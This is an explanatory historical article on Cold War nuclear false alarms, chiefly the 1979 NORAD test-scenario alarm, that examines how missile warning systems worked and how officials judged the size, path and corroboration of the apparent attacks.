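# Nuclear False Alarms and the Size of the Apparent Attack: 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

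## How missile warnings reach the people who judge them

A nuclear false alarm is a warning of missile attack when no attack is under way. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built a network of satellites, radars and computers to detect missiles in flight, and both networks have given false alarms. Four cases are the best known. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning displays. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused American displays to show counts of missiles that did not exist. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American launches, and on 25 January 1995 the Russian system detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Each time, people had minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

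The size of the apparent attack was the stated main reason for dismissing the warning only in 1983, though popular accounts often use it to explain the other cases too. In 1979, 1980 and 1995, people relied more on sensors that showed nothing, displays that contradicted each other, or the path of the rocket. What they could check, and how long they had, depended on the route a warning took from the launch site to the command post.

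### From the rocket motor to the radar

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes the American system at the time, in which satellites detected a launch and ground radars then tracked the missile.

The satellites look for heat. Air Force Space Command's *Defense Support Program Satellites* (2010) puts their orbit at 22,300 miles, the height at which a satellite circles once a day and so stays above the same part of the Earth. Each early satellite carried an infrared telescope with a row of 2,048 detectors, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*. The telescope pointed 7.5 degrees off the satellite's axis, and the satellite turned six times a minute, so the telescope swept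 the face of the Earth and returned to each point every ten seconds. The system could estimate the type of missile and where it was going from the temperature, position and movement of a hot spot. The satellites sent their data to ground stations at Nurrungar in Australia and near Denver, Colorado.

To judge whether a hot spot was a missile, the system compared it with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals. Hart and Goldwater described a continuing problem in making the sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the operators with irrelevant detections. In practice, the system erred on the side of sensitivity, and people judged which detections were launches.

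Some minutes after launch, the missile would come within range of a ground radar. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in Greenland, Alaska and England, would have the first radars to detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly from land bases. The newer PAVE PAWS radars in Massachusetts and California would be the first to detect submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) off the east and west coasts.

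The Defense Department required data from two different parts of the warning system, satellites and radars, to detect and confirm an attack, according to *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. The military calls this "dual phenomenology". A satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, while a radar detects radio waves reflected by a solid object, so the same thing is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both at the same place and time. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look hot to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental research group, has documented an error on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit as an incoming submarine-launched missile. The rocket body had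 no burning motor, so a satellite would have detected no launch.

Corroboration is agreement of this kind from a second sensor or data path that does not depend on the first. A lack of corroboration is evidence against an attack only when the second sensor should already have detected something. BMEWS could give about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM, which took about 30 minutes to reach its target, so an empty BMEWS screen was no evidence either way during roughly the first half of the flight.

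The satellites gave earlier warning than the radars because they watched the launch areas themselves, while the radars covered only the approaches. Hamre and colleagues noted that by 1981 radars built to give the first warning had become mainly a means of confirming what the satellites reported. The earliest count of missiles is not the best one, however. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains, in describing the Soviet network, that radars measure trajectories more accurately than satellites, which helps in estimating the scale of an attack.

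The two-sensor rule remained in use after the Cold War. US Strategic Command, which took over responsibility for American nuclear forces, still used it to set the threat level of a possible missile event, according to a Nautilus Institute essay on a later instruction from the command.

### Computers and command posts

Sensor data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that collects missile warning data and judges whether North America is under attack. Its command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, describes two sets of computers used for missile warning. One processed and displayed the warning data. The other handled communications, receiving messages from the sensors, formatting them and routing them to their destinations. The auditors judged the communications computers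 the most critical element of the system because all traffic passed through them.

Three other command posts received NORAD's results. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was the Pentagon's main command post, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, stood ready to replace it. Hart and Goldwater's description shows that these posts did not all receive the same raw evidence:

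| Sensor | What it detected | Attack it would report | Who received its data directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Heat of the burning motor | ICBMs and SLBMs, shortly after launch | All four command posts |
| PAVE PAWS radars | Radar echo | SLBMs off the east and west coasts | All four command posts |
| BMEWS radars | Radar echo | ICBMs, several minutes later | NORAD only |
| PARCS radar, North Dakota | Radar echo | ICBMs near the end of their flight | NORAD only |
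| Older radars in Florida | Radar echo | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | NORAD only |

For a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon could compare two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD's analysis. BMEWS data on a land-based attack reached the officer only after NORAD had processed it.

This arrangement left a gap in the two-sensor check. Satellites and radars are independent, but their data ran through the same computers in Cheyenne Mountain. If an error entered there, NORAD could send messages reporting an attack that no sensor had detected, and an officer elsewhere could discover the error only by looking at a direct feed or telephoning NORAD. The false alarms of 1979 and June 1980 both began in the computers.

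### Three levels of conference

When a possible threat or ambiguous data appeared, the four command posts discussed it in a formal conference call. There were three levels.

A Missile Display Conference brought together the duty officers and lasted until the commander of NORAD judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They tried to determine what the threat was and could direct early steps to help American forces survive it, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. If the threat persisted, a Missile Attack Conference would add the president and all other senior personnel. Nobody had convened such a conference by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported.

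In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences, the lowest level of call, or a little over four a day. They held another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Hart and Goldwater gave no reason for the increase, but they said every routine conference followed either a real physical signal at a sensor or a change in how the sensors were set up. Faults in computers and communications equipment were a separate and much rarer source of error. NORAD spokesmen put them at two or three a year, but this was an estimate from memory because the command had kept no record of them before June 1980.

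An officer on one of these calls therefore had long experience of alarming signals that turned out to be harmless. The record of those signals is useful for learning what harmless ones look like, but anyone training a model on it would have no example of a real attack.

Very few cases went further. Hart and Goldwater listed four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980. Two were for the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, one was for the Mount Hebo radar report, and one was for a real Soviet exercise on 15 March 1980, when four submarine missiles flew from the area of the Kuril Islands. The estimated path of one missile could have ended in the United States. The General Accounting Office listed a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, but Hart and Goldwater's fairly detailed account of that day does not mention one.

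### How many minutes

An ICBM would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the Soviet Union. A missile launched from a submarine could arrive in 15 minutes, or sooner if aimed at a coastal target such as Washington.

The satellites had increased warning time since the 1960s. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives about 15 minutes for BMEWS alone and 25 to 30 minutes for the satellites. Older coastal radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine launch. The time left for judgement was shorter than these figures, because officers first had to detect and confirm the attack, and after any decision they still had to alert forces and pass on orders. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member and later Secretary of Defense, recalled in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski,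 reckoned the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the warning system's ground sensors and command posts before the first ICBM landed, so Hart and Goldwater assumed that the full system might be available only briefly after detection. Hamre and colleagues pointed out that spending more on sensors would give a president more information about an attack but no more time to decide what to do. Ambiguous data left even less time, because each extra check took minutes away from the decision.

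### Launching on warning or waiting

How quickly a government must judge a warning depends on what it plans to do in response. Under a policy of launch on warning, it is ready to fire missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack, which means waiting for nuclear explosions on its own territory and then retaliating with whatever survives.

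The National Security Archive has traced American interest in launching on warning to the late 1950s. In mid-1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, observed that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to ready its missiles and fire them before Soviet warheads could destroy them. The argument had grown stronger by about 1980, because Soviet ICBMs had become accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their hardened silos. The case for waiting rested partly on submarines, because Hamre and colleagues expected those at sea to stay safe for another decade or so, which meant the United States could retaliate even after losing its silos. Waiting also allows an attack to be confirmed by nuclear explosions, which a computer fault cannot easily imitate and which the warning satellites carried detectors to register.

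Planners could partly exempt bombers from this choice, because crews could start their engines or even take off on an uncertain warning and commanders could still call them back. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, so launching on warning is irreversible even if the warning proves false.

From the late 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch under attack, which successive administrations kept. The analyst Bruce Blair has argued that this option weakened an earlier safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. William Odom also criticized launch under attack while he was a White House adviser, in a document published by the National Security Archive (2019). The same collection includes a directive from President Reagan whose criteria for nuclear planning covered launch on warning.

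### The Soviet chain

The Soviet Union built its own version of the two-step system. Its satellites followed elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. They sent their data to a control centre, Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. Warnings went from there to the headquarters of the missile warning army, which belonged to the Air Defence Forces, and on to the General Staff, which could alert the political leadership. Early-warning radars around the country's edge supplied the second kind of evidence.

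The Soviet side faced similar time pressure. Podvig gives 17 to 22 minutes for a submarine missile aimed at Moscow, and the first generation of Soviet satellites could not detect submarine launches. He argues that such short times tend to make assessment and decision "almost automatic", though historians disagree about whether the Soviet leadership would really have launched on warning. Podvig infers from Soviet planners' decisions that they required the network to detect a strike large enough to endanger the country's ability to retaliate, but not isolated launches.

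## What makes an apparent attack plausible

A plausibility check is a judgement about whether a reported attack looks like one an enemy would make. Officers on a conference call could base it on the number of missiles, the order of the reports, the path of the object, readings from other sensors or the state of relations with Moscow. These grounds are separate, so a warning can look convincing on one and absurd on another. Popular accounts tend to merge them into a single hunch that something was wrong.

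| Question | Evidence it needs | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Size:** is the number of missiles one an enemy would choose? | A count, and an idea of how the enemy would plan an attack | Shortly after launch, though the count may still be growing |
| **Consistency:** do the reports agree with each other and unfold as a real launch would? | Several displays to compare, and the order in which sensors should respond | Within seconds if displays conflict, over several minutes for the full sequence |
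| **Destination:** where is the object going? | Position and speed at two or more points on its path | Roughly from satellites, more exactly once a radar has tracked it |
| **Corroboration:** does another sensor see it? | A second sensor that should already have the object in view | Minutes after the first report, and for an ICBM perhaps halfway through its flight |
| **Politics:** does the political situation make an attack likely? | Intelligence about the enemy's leaders and forces | Largely before the alarm |

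Judging whether an attack's size is plausible takes both a count and an idea of what attack the enemy would plan, which no sensor can provide. The count could also be vague. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes exercises from the 1960s in which leaders knew, at best, that a more or less large number of warheads was on its way, roughly where and when they would land, and perhaps which country had fired them. Planners hoped that satellites would show more clearly whether one or a few explosions were an accident or the start of a salvo. A low count early in an attack leaves the same doubt.

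An alarm from PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, failed on consistency on 21 June 1978. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wrote in a White House memo, *Daily Report Item* (1978), that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. Satellites and other radars should have reported real missiles long before PARCS did. NORAD traced the alarm to a computer mistake within seven minutes. Consistency overlaps with corroboration here, since the sequence was wrong because the earlier sensors had reported nothing.

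A radar can quickly show where a missile is headed once its motor has burned out, because the missile then coasts along a predictable path. The BMEWS search radars sent out two flat beams, called fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. According to *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (Electronics World, August 1960), the radar measured the missile's position and velocity as it crossed the lower fan and again, seconds later, as it crossed the upper one. From these measurements a computer calculated the launch point, the impact area and the time of impact. Planners expected to predict the point of impact to within a 300-mile radius, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history. This would show which part of the continent was in danger, but could not distinguish an attack on a missile base from one on a nearby city.

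Corroboration can be slow because a second sensor may not detect the missile until it comes into view. From 1968 until 1974 the United States reduced this delay with radio stations on either side of the Soviet Union and China. The stations picked up the disturbance a missile made as it passed through the upper atmosphere. According to Wainstein and colleagues, this happened five to seven minutes after launch. In 1966 and 1967 the network detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches.

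Officers judge an alarm partly by political evidence, much of which they have before the alarm sounds. American commanders watched for signs that Soviet leaders were preparing their forces, and the National Security Archive notes that Washington thought war more likely to grow out of a confrontation than to start without warning. This expectation makes a sudden alarm less believable in quiet times, but it can make a false one more believable in a crisis. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile due to land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* explains that a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba was running when a real satellite came over the horizon. Because of the crisis, people already feared a missile from Cuba. NORAD learned that the report was false when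 nothing exploded at the predicted time.

### Why a first strike should be large

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's forces or command before they can be used. If it leaves most of those forces intact, the attacker has started a nuclear war and still faces nearly full retaliation.

A small first strike looks pointless against a large nuclear force. Wainstein and colleagues counted about 2,650 major US strategic missiles and bombers in 1968, including about a thousand ICBMs in separate silos. Five missiles that each destroyed one silo would leave more than 99 percent of the total. A warhead on an airfield could destroy many bombers at once, but in the early 1960s SAC kept half its force ready to take off within 15 minutes, and no missile could reliably hit a submarine at sea. An attacker hoping to limit retaliation would therefore have to strike hundreds of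 targets at almost the same time.

American planning for war with the Soviet Union followed similar reasoning. The National Security Archive describes a class of "time urgent" targets that planners wanted to destroy as fast as possible, including air defences, nuclear command centres, and missile and air bases. The figure of hundreds is an inference from how many such targets a superpower had, since these categories don't give a missile count. The figure also depends on the period, because the expected attack was about as large as the enemy's arsenal allowed. When the Air Force drew up its requirement for BMEWS in 1957, it planned to detect a "barrage" of ICBMs, but Ray records an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union could launch only 100 by 1960.

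In routine readings of satellite data, analysts could also use the number of launches, along with their trajectories, to distinguish missile tests from an attack. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, expected an attack to be massive and judged a report of five missiles against that expectation.

The expectation that a real attack would be large is much weaker for submarines. Wainstein and colleagues reasoned that a sudden gathering of Soviet missile submarines near the American coast would risk detection by the Navy and give the attack away, but a limited number could approach undetected and fire without warning at command centres, communications sites and bomber bases. An attacker who valued surprise could therefore have reason to open with a small salvo and follow with the larger attack.

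NORAD officers also considered attacks that were not first strikes. In the early 1960s Time reviewed a television dramatization of their work in which an officer proposes "a way to blow up Detroit". In his scenario, the Soviet Union fires one missile at the city, then telephones President Kennedy to apologise for a terrible mistake. The officer asks his colleagues what NORAD should advise the president to do. The attack in this scenario is real, even though one missile is far too few to disarm the United States.

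### October 1960: the moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, days after the BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, the moon rose into its beams. Its designers had built it to detect objects up to about 3,000 miles away and had apparently not considered that it would also receive echoes from the moon, almost a quarter of a million miles away. Donald MacKenzie describes the result in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), quoted in the blog post *SAGE* (2011). The software counted repeated echoes from the moon as many separate objects, and stray energy from the edges of the beam added more. The alarm indicator at NORAD rose to level five, the highest, which was supposed to mean 99.9 percent certainty of an attack.

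Accounts disagree widely about how large the attack appeared. Time reported more than a hundred objects, while the Union of Concerned Scientists puts the number in the dozens. In December 1960 the National Guardian, a partisan American weekly, described "apparently a mass attack". *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report from more than a year later, says the radar signalled a single ICBM. Most accounts describe a mass attack. If they are right, its size gave little reason for doubt, because planners had built the radar to detect a barrage and a hundred missiles would have matched the estimate of the Soviet force.

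The official histories by Ray and by Wainstein and colleagues both report that NORAD treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no impact points. The moon reached the upper radar fan 20 minutes after crossing the lower one, whereas a missile would have taken seconds. Gene McManus, a former radar technician at Thule, recalled in Radomes' *BMEWS* that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the echoes did not fit the computer's model of a real threat. NORAD's map of North America showed none of the shrinking ellipses that would have marked predicted targets, and the display of minutes to impact stayed blank.

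This alarm was judged false mainly because the objects did not appear to be heading anywhere, and partly because an alarm at the highest level should have come with targets but did not. No other BMEWS radar or warning satellite could corroborate it, since the radar in Alaska began operating in September 1961, the one in England in 1963, and the first operational warning satellite reached orbit in 1971. Thule itself still lacked the tracking radar that was meant to reduce false alarms.

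In a better-known version of the story, told in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asks his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is. Slemon calls off the alert when he learns that Khrushchev is in New York at the United Nations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, citing Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), says more briefly that Khrushchev's visit raised doubts about the attack.

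Khrushchev was indeed in New York that day for the General Assembly. But neither official history mentions him, and in Time's early account the commander decides after the computers show no launch point or impact points. These accounts are brief, so the omission does not prove that nobody asked about him. The popular retelling also gets details wrong that are easier to check. It places the officers inside Cheyenne Mountain, when NORAD still worked from a building at Ent Air Force Base, and it treats the lack of confirmation from the Alaskan and English radars as a clue, although neither was operating yet. Slemon may well have asked about Khrushchev and found the answer reassuring, but there is little good evidence that the answer settled the matter, and the missing impact points were enough to justify the decision.

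It is also uncertain how calmly people reached that judgement. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, found accounts ranging from a calm check of the system to a "sense of panic". Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" that ended with a telephone call to Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the radar project. Holmes recognised the moon from a description of the signals. Engineers then modified the system to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer.

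### 3 October 1979: one missile off Oregon

The apparent attack reported by the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, was small from the start. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command post telephoned Odom and added him to a Threat Assessment Conference. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski from the same day, Odom (1979) wrote that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The predicted impact point was in the Pacific, 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

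A single missile aimed at open water made no sense as a first strike, but that did not end the alarm. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered raising it to a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Odom thought the rules technically required this, but the officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

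Corroboration settled the case, helped by the passing of the expected impact time. Waiting for that time is a simple check, but if the missile is real, the check gives no answer until it explodes. Odom found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

NORAD's repeated statement that it had "high confidence in the system" did not help him much, because a sensor can work properly and still track something that isn't a missile. The Mount Hebo radar had detected a real object, the falling rocket body, and misidentified it. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had also reported a track with high confidence, and it was accurately following a piece of falling space debris.

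### March 1980: a training launch with a threatening path

Five months later, the Soviet Union launched real missiles in an exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches there were not unusual, but the early estimate of one missile's path left a wide area where it might land. That area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). NORAD and the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March and ended it five minutes later, after better tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, a peninsula in the Soviet Far East.

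Odom wrote that the 1980 alarm involved two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four. In both accounts only one missile had a threatening path, and the alarm was resolved by determining where it was headed. A second sensor could have confirmed the launches without showing that they were harmless. The political context was mixed evidence of an attack, because such launches were routine but the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan less than three months before.

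In both alarms, a single apparent threat was enough to bring senior people onto the line. The procedure that Hart and Goldwater describe set no minimum number of missiles; the NORAD commander needed only to judge a threat possible. The precautions were also easy to reverse. In March 1980, SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started to roll towards take-off. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but he judged it prudent to convene one from what he heard on the line. The people involved could take one missile seriously enough to prepare for an attack without believing that a first strike would involve only one.

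## The 1979 test scenario: a false attack of believable size

On the morning of 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and three other American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. All the missiles came from a simulation that NORAD was using to test its computers. Five weeks earlier, a single missile had been reported off Oregon, which made no sense as a first strike. This attack was as large as planners thought a first strike should be, so an officer judging by size alone would have believed it.

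### The first eight minutes

The fullest official account is a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown timed the main judgements. The Air Force Historical Foundation adds two more times in a short anniversary note, though a careless one that dates the film *WarGames* to 1980 instead of 1983. Geoffrey Forden of MIT, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the start shortly before 9 a.m. Together the accounts give this order:

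| Time from the start | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack appears on the displays. NORAD's staff begin the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon convenes a Threat Assessment Conference | Brown |
| Under 1 minute | Officials at SAC and the NMCC notice anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced | Brown |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's own staff begin to find inconsistencies | Brown |
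| 3 minutes | The test data stop flowing to the live side of the computer system | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | Officials judge the threat spurious | Brown |
| 8 minutes | NORAD assesses that no strategic attack is under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |

The six-minute and eight-minute figures could both be right. Brown counted from the first alarm to the judgement that the threat was spurious, while the foundation counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, so its count may have started earlier, ended later or both. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, also gives less than six minutes, but Defense Department officials cleared its text, so it does not independently confirm Brown's figure.

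A 2020 National Security Archive headline said nearly the opposite, that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The most likely explanation is that someone overlooked the word "no". NORAD gave its assessment as a level of confidence that an attack was in progress. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's "assessed confidence" had been "no" in all of them. If NORAD reported "no" confidence at the eight-minute mark, that would match the foundation's note exactly, and missing the "no" would reverse the meaning.

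The conference procedure supports this reading. A NORAD assessment of medium or high confidence would have immediately turned the Threat Assessment Conference into a Missile Attack Conference. Brown wrote that officials considered that step unnecessary, and Hart and Goldwater's record of conferences confirms that nobody took it.

The headline's figure of 1,400 missiles is easier to accept. Brown's figure of "over 200" counted only the submarine-launched missiles on the display. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) also refers to reports from this period of more than a thousand incoming missiles.

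### How a test reached the live displays

In 1979 NORAD was still developing the 427M, the computer system that processed its warnings. According to the General Accounting Office, it consisted of 84 computers running more than ten million software instructions. It was due to reach initial operational capability in November 1981, five years late. NORAD was therefore testing unfinished software on the same system it used to watch for an attack.

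When Senator Hart visited NORAD after the alarm and asked why the command had allowed such testing, officers told him that they had earlier recommended a separate, isolated computer for it. The request had failed for "lack of funds", according to a December 1979 NORAD message found by the National Security Archive.

In the Air Force article *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, Dave Smith writes that testers planned to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system on 9 November, with hundreds of artificial launch messages from satellites and radars. The simulation ran on the operational system instead. Brown's memo fits this account, because he told Carter that in future nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. According to the telegram to NATO allies, only part of the recorded scenario went out to other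 commands.

The alarm occurred when output from a deliberately run simulation crossed into the live warning display, a transfer the National Security Archive describes as inexplicable. Popular accounts usually say instead that someone loaded the wrong tape. Forden and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, both describe a training tape put into the computer by mistake. There was a recording, which the State Department called a "test tape", but the testers had not confused it with another tape.

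The wrong-tape story also gives a cause that the investigators never established. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that he was not sure whether human error, computer error or both had caused the false alarm. NORAD later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". None of these accounts explains why it could not. The failure may have depended on the exact state of several connected machines, or on a step that someone took without noticing, and in either case repeating the planned test would not reproduce it. Smith's version, in which the testers ran the scenario on the wrong system, gives a more definite cause than Hartinger did four months after the event.

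### Why the attack looked real, and what exposed it

A simulated attack is a useful test of warning software only if it resembles a real one. Forden describes the attack shown on the displays as aimed at the American command system and nuclear forces, in a pattern officers could recognise. Wright says they had practised responding to just this kind of attack.

The false attack looked real enough that NORAD's operations staff did not dismiss it at once. Brown told Carter that the indications were "not immediately identifiable as spurious" to them, and he thought they had been right to start the procedures for a mass raid. NORAD officers gave Senator Hart a more reassuring account, saying they had seen a "very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset. Both accounts can be true if the staff were unsure only for the first minute. But Hart had asked why nobody had informed the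 president, so the officers had a reason to stress how early their doubts began.

An officer checking the attack's size would have found it believable, because 1,400 missiles is a reasonable number to send against America's silos, bomber bases and command posts. The officer would probably have found the attack pattern believable too. Whoever wrote the scenario was trying to reproduce what American experts expected the Soviet Union to do, and the officer would have judged the pattern by much the same expectations.

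The lack of corroboration from the sensors showed that the attack was simulated. Brown reported that the warning satellites and their transmission systems were operating normally but had detected none of the launches shown on NORAD's display. The radars were also operating normally and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. It mattered that the sensors were working, because a broken one would also have reported nothing.

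Brown credited the early detection at SAC and the Pentagon to "direct paths" from the sensors to the people using their data. Those paths did not run through NORAD's computers, so the simulation could not reach them. If Smith is right that the scenario included artificial messages from both satellites and radars, this separation was essential, because the two kinds of sensor would have appeared to agree inside NORAD's computers. A program that checked only for agreement there would have confirmed the attack.

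Brown also referred to "other anomalies" that he did not describe, so somebody may have noticed a flaw in the simulated attack itself. But both of his examples are of sensors that should have detected missiles and did not. Forden likewise writes that officers cancelled the alert after reviewing the raw satellite data and checking with the radars.

Wright says low tensions with the Soviet Union also helped make people sceptical from the beginning. But the National Security Archive says relations had already worsened over the previous year, and American diplomats had been hostages in Tehran since 4 November. Brown did not mention the political situation among the reasons for dismissing the alarm. It may have made the warning less frightening, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's judgement.

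Checking the sensors worked partly because no real missiles happened to be in flight. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the archive summarises, argued that the false alarm could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. The satellites would then have detected real launches, and officers would have had to work out that a few real missiles did not confirm the hundreds on the display. Wright adds that a communications failure could have cut off the radar reports when people needed them.

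### What the alarm set in motion

NORAD alerted its interceptor aircraft across the continent, and at least ten fighters took off. According to the telegram to NATO allies, none of them carried nuclear weapons and all were called back within minutes. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the president or the Secretary of Defense on board. Forden reports that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of a massive attack.

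Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces did anything more. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told President Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or put any American nuclear force on higher alert. Brown wanted to reassure Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and admitted other mistakes in the same memo. Bomber crews did go to their aircraft and start the engines during the alarms of June 1980, and later writers may have misplaced that detail in 1979. The preliminary warning at the missile centres is consistent with Brown's statement, since crews can receive a warning without being ordered to raise their readiness.

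Brown counted the launch of the fighters and the command post among the things that had gone wrong, and he told Carter that officials were reviewing the procedures for both. Overall, he concluded that human judgement had overridden a computer mistake as intended, but later critics disputed this.

Carter was less satisfied and wrote on the memo, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately," according to *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of documents from his presidency. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened.

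### The call at three in the morning

The most famous story about this alarm is one Brzezinski told Robert Gates, who included it in his memoirs. The National Security Archive reproduces the passage. Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning and tells him that the Soviet Union has launched 250 missiles. Brzezinski asks him to confirm the launch and the targets, and wants to be sure that SAC is getting its planes into the air. Odom calls back and says there are 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski plans to call the president, Odom calls a third time and says that the other warning systems have reported no launches. Brzezinski has let his wife sleep, expecting everyone to be dead within half an hour. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes put into the computer by mistake.

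The story's cause and ending match the 9 November alarm, and its figure of 250 is not far from Brown's count of submarine missiles. But the hour does not match if the alarm began shortly before nine in the morning, when it was daytime in both Washington and Colorado. The story has nevertheless shaped accounts of the alarm. UPI (2019), for example, describes NORAD's analysts watching the missiles on their monitors at 3 a.m.

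Odom's notes from the period, which the archive published in 2020, cast further doubt on whether the call took place as Brzezinski described it. Brzezinski may have combined two alarms. Odom did receive a warning call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, but it concerned one missile, and he wrote to Brzezinski afterwards to tell him about a conference that Brzezinski had not joined.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is a better candidate for the second event mixed into the story. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) places that conference call in the early morning, and the National Security Archive quotes Odom as having "monitored the call last night" and found it "eerie". The number of missiles displayed also jumped that night, as it does in the story. The match is imperfect, though, because the June alarm did not involve exercise tapes.

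Carter's complaint that nobody had told him at once does not rule out Brzezinski's story, which also ends before he reaches the president. Brzezinski may have taken a call on 9 November and later misremembered the hour. But his story is too uncertain to establish how many missiles the displays showed or how close anyone came to calling Carter.

### Brezhnev's protest

Newspapers reported the alarm within days, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private message about it. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered the message to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance on 13 November. Vance described the visit as "today" in a note to Carter dated the 13th, which the National Security Archive has published, though some later accounts give the 14th.

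Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He objected particularly that, according to press reports, officers had not told the president or the Secretary of Defense. He wrote that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without their knowledge.

Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. NATO was due to decide in December whether to station new nuclear missiles in Europe, and he expected the Soviet Union to use the alarm to turn public opinion against the missiles. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it pointless to look for hidden motives. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would not be concerned if a similar Soviet alarm sent a dozen planes into the air.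 He added that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

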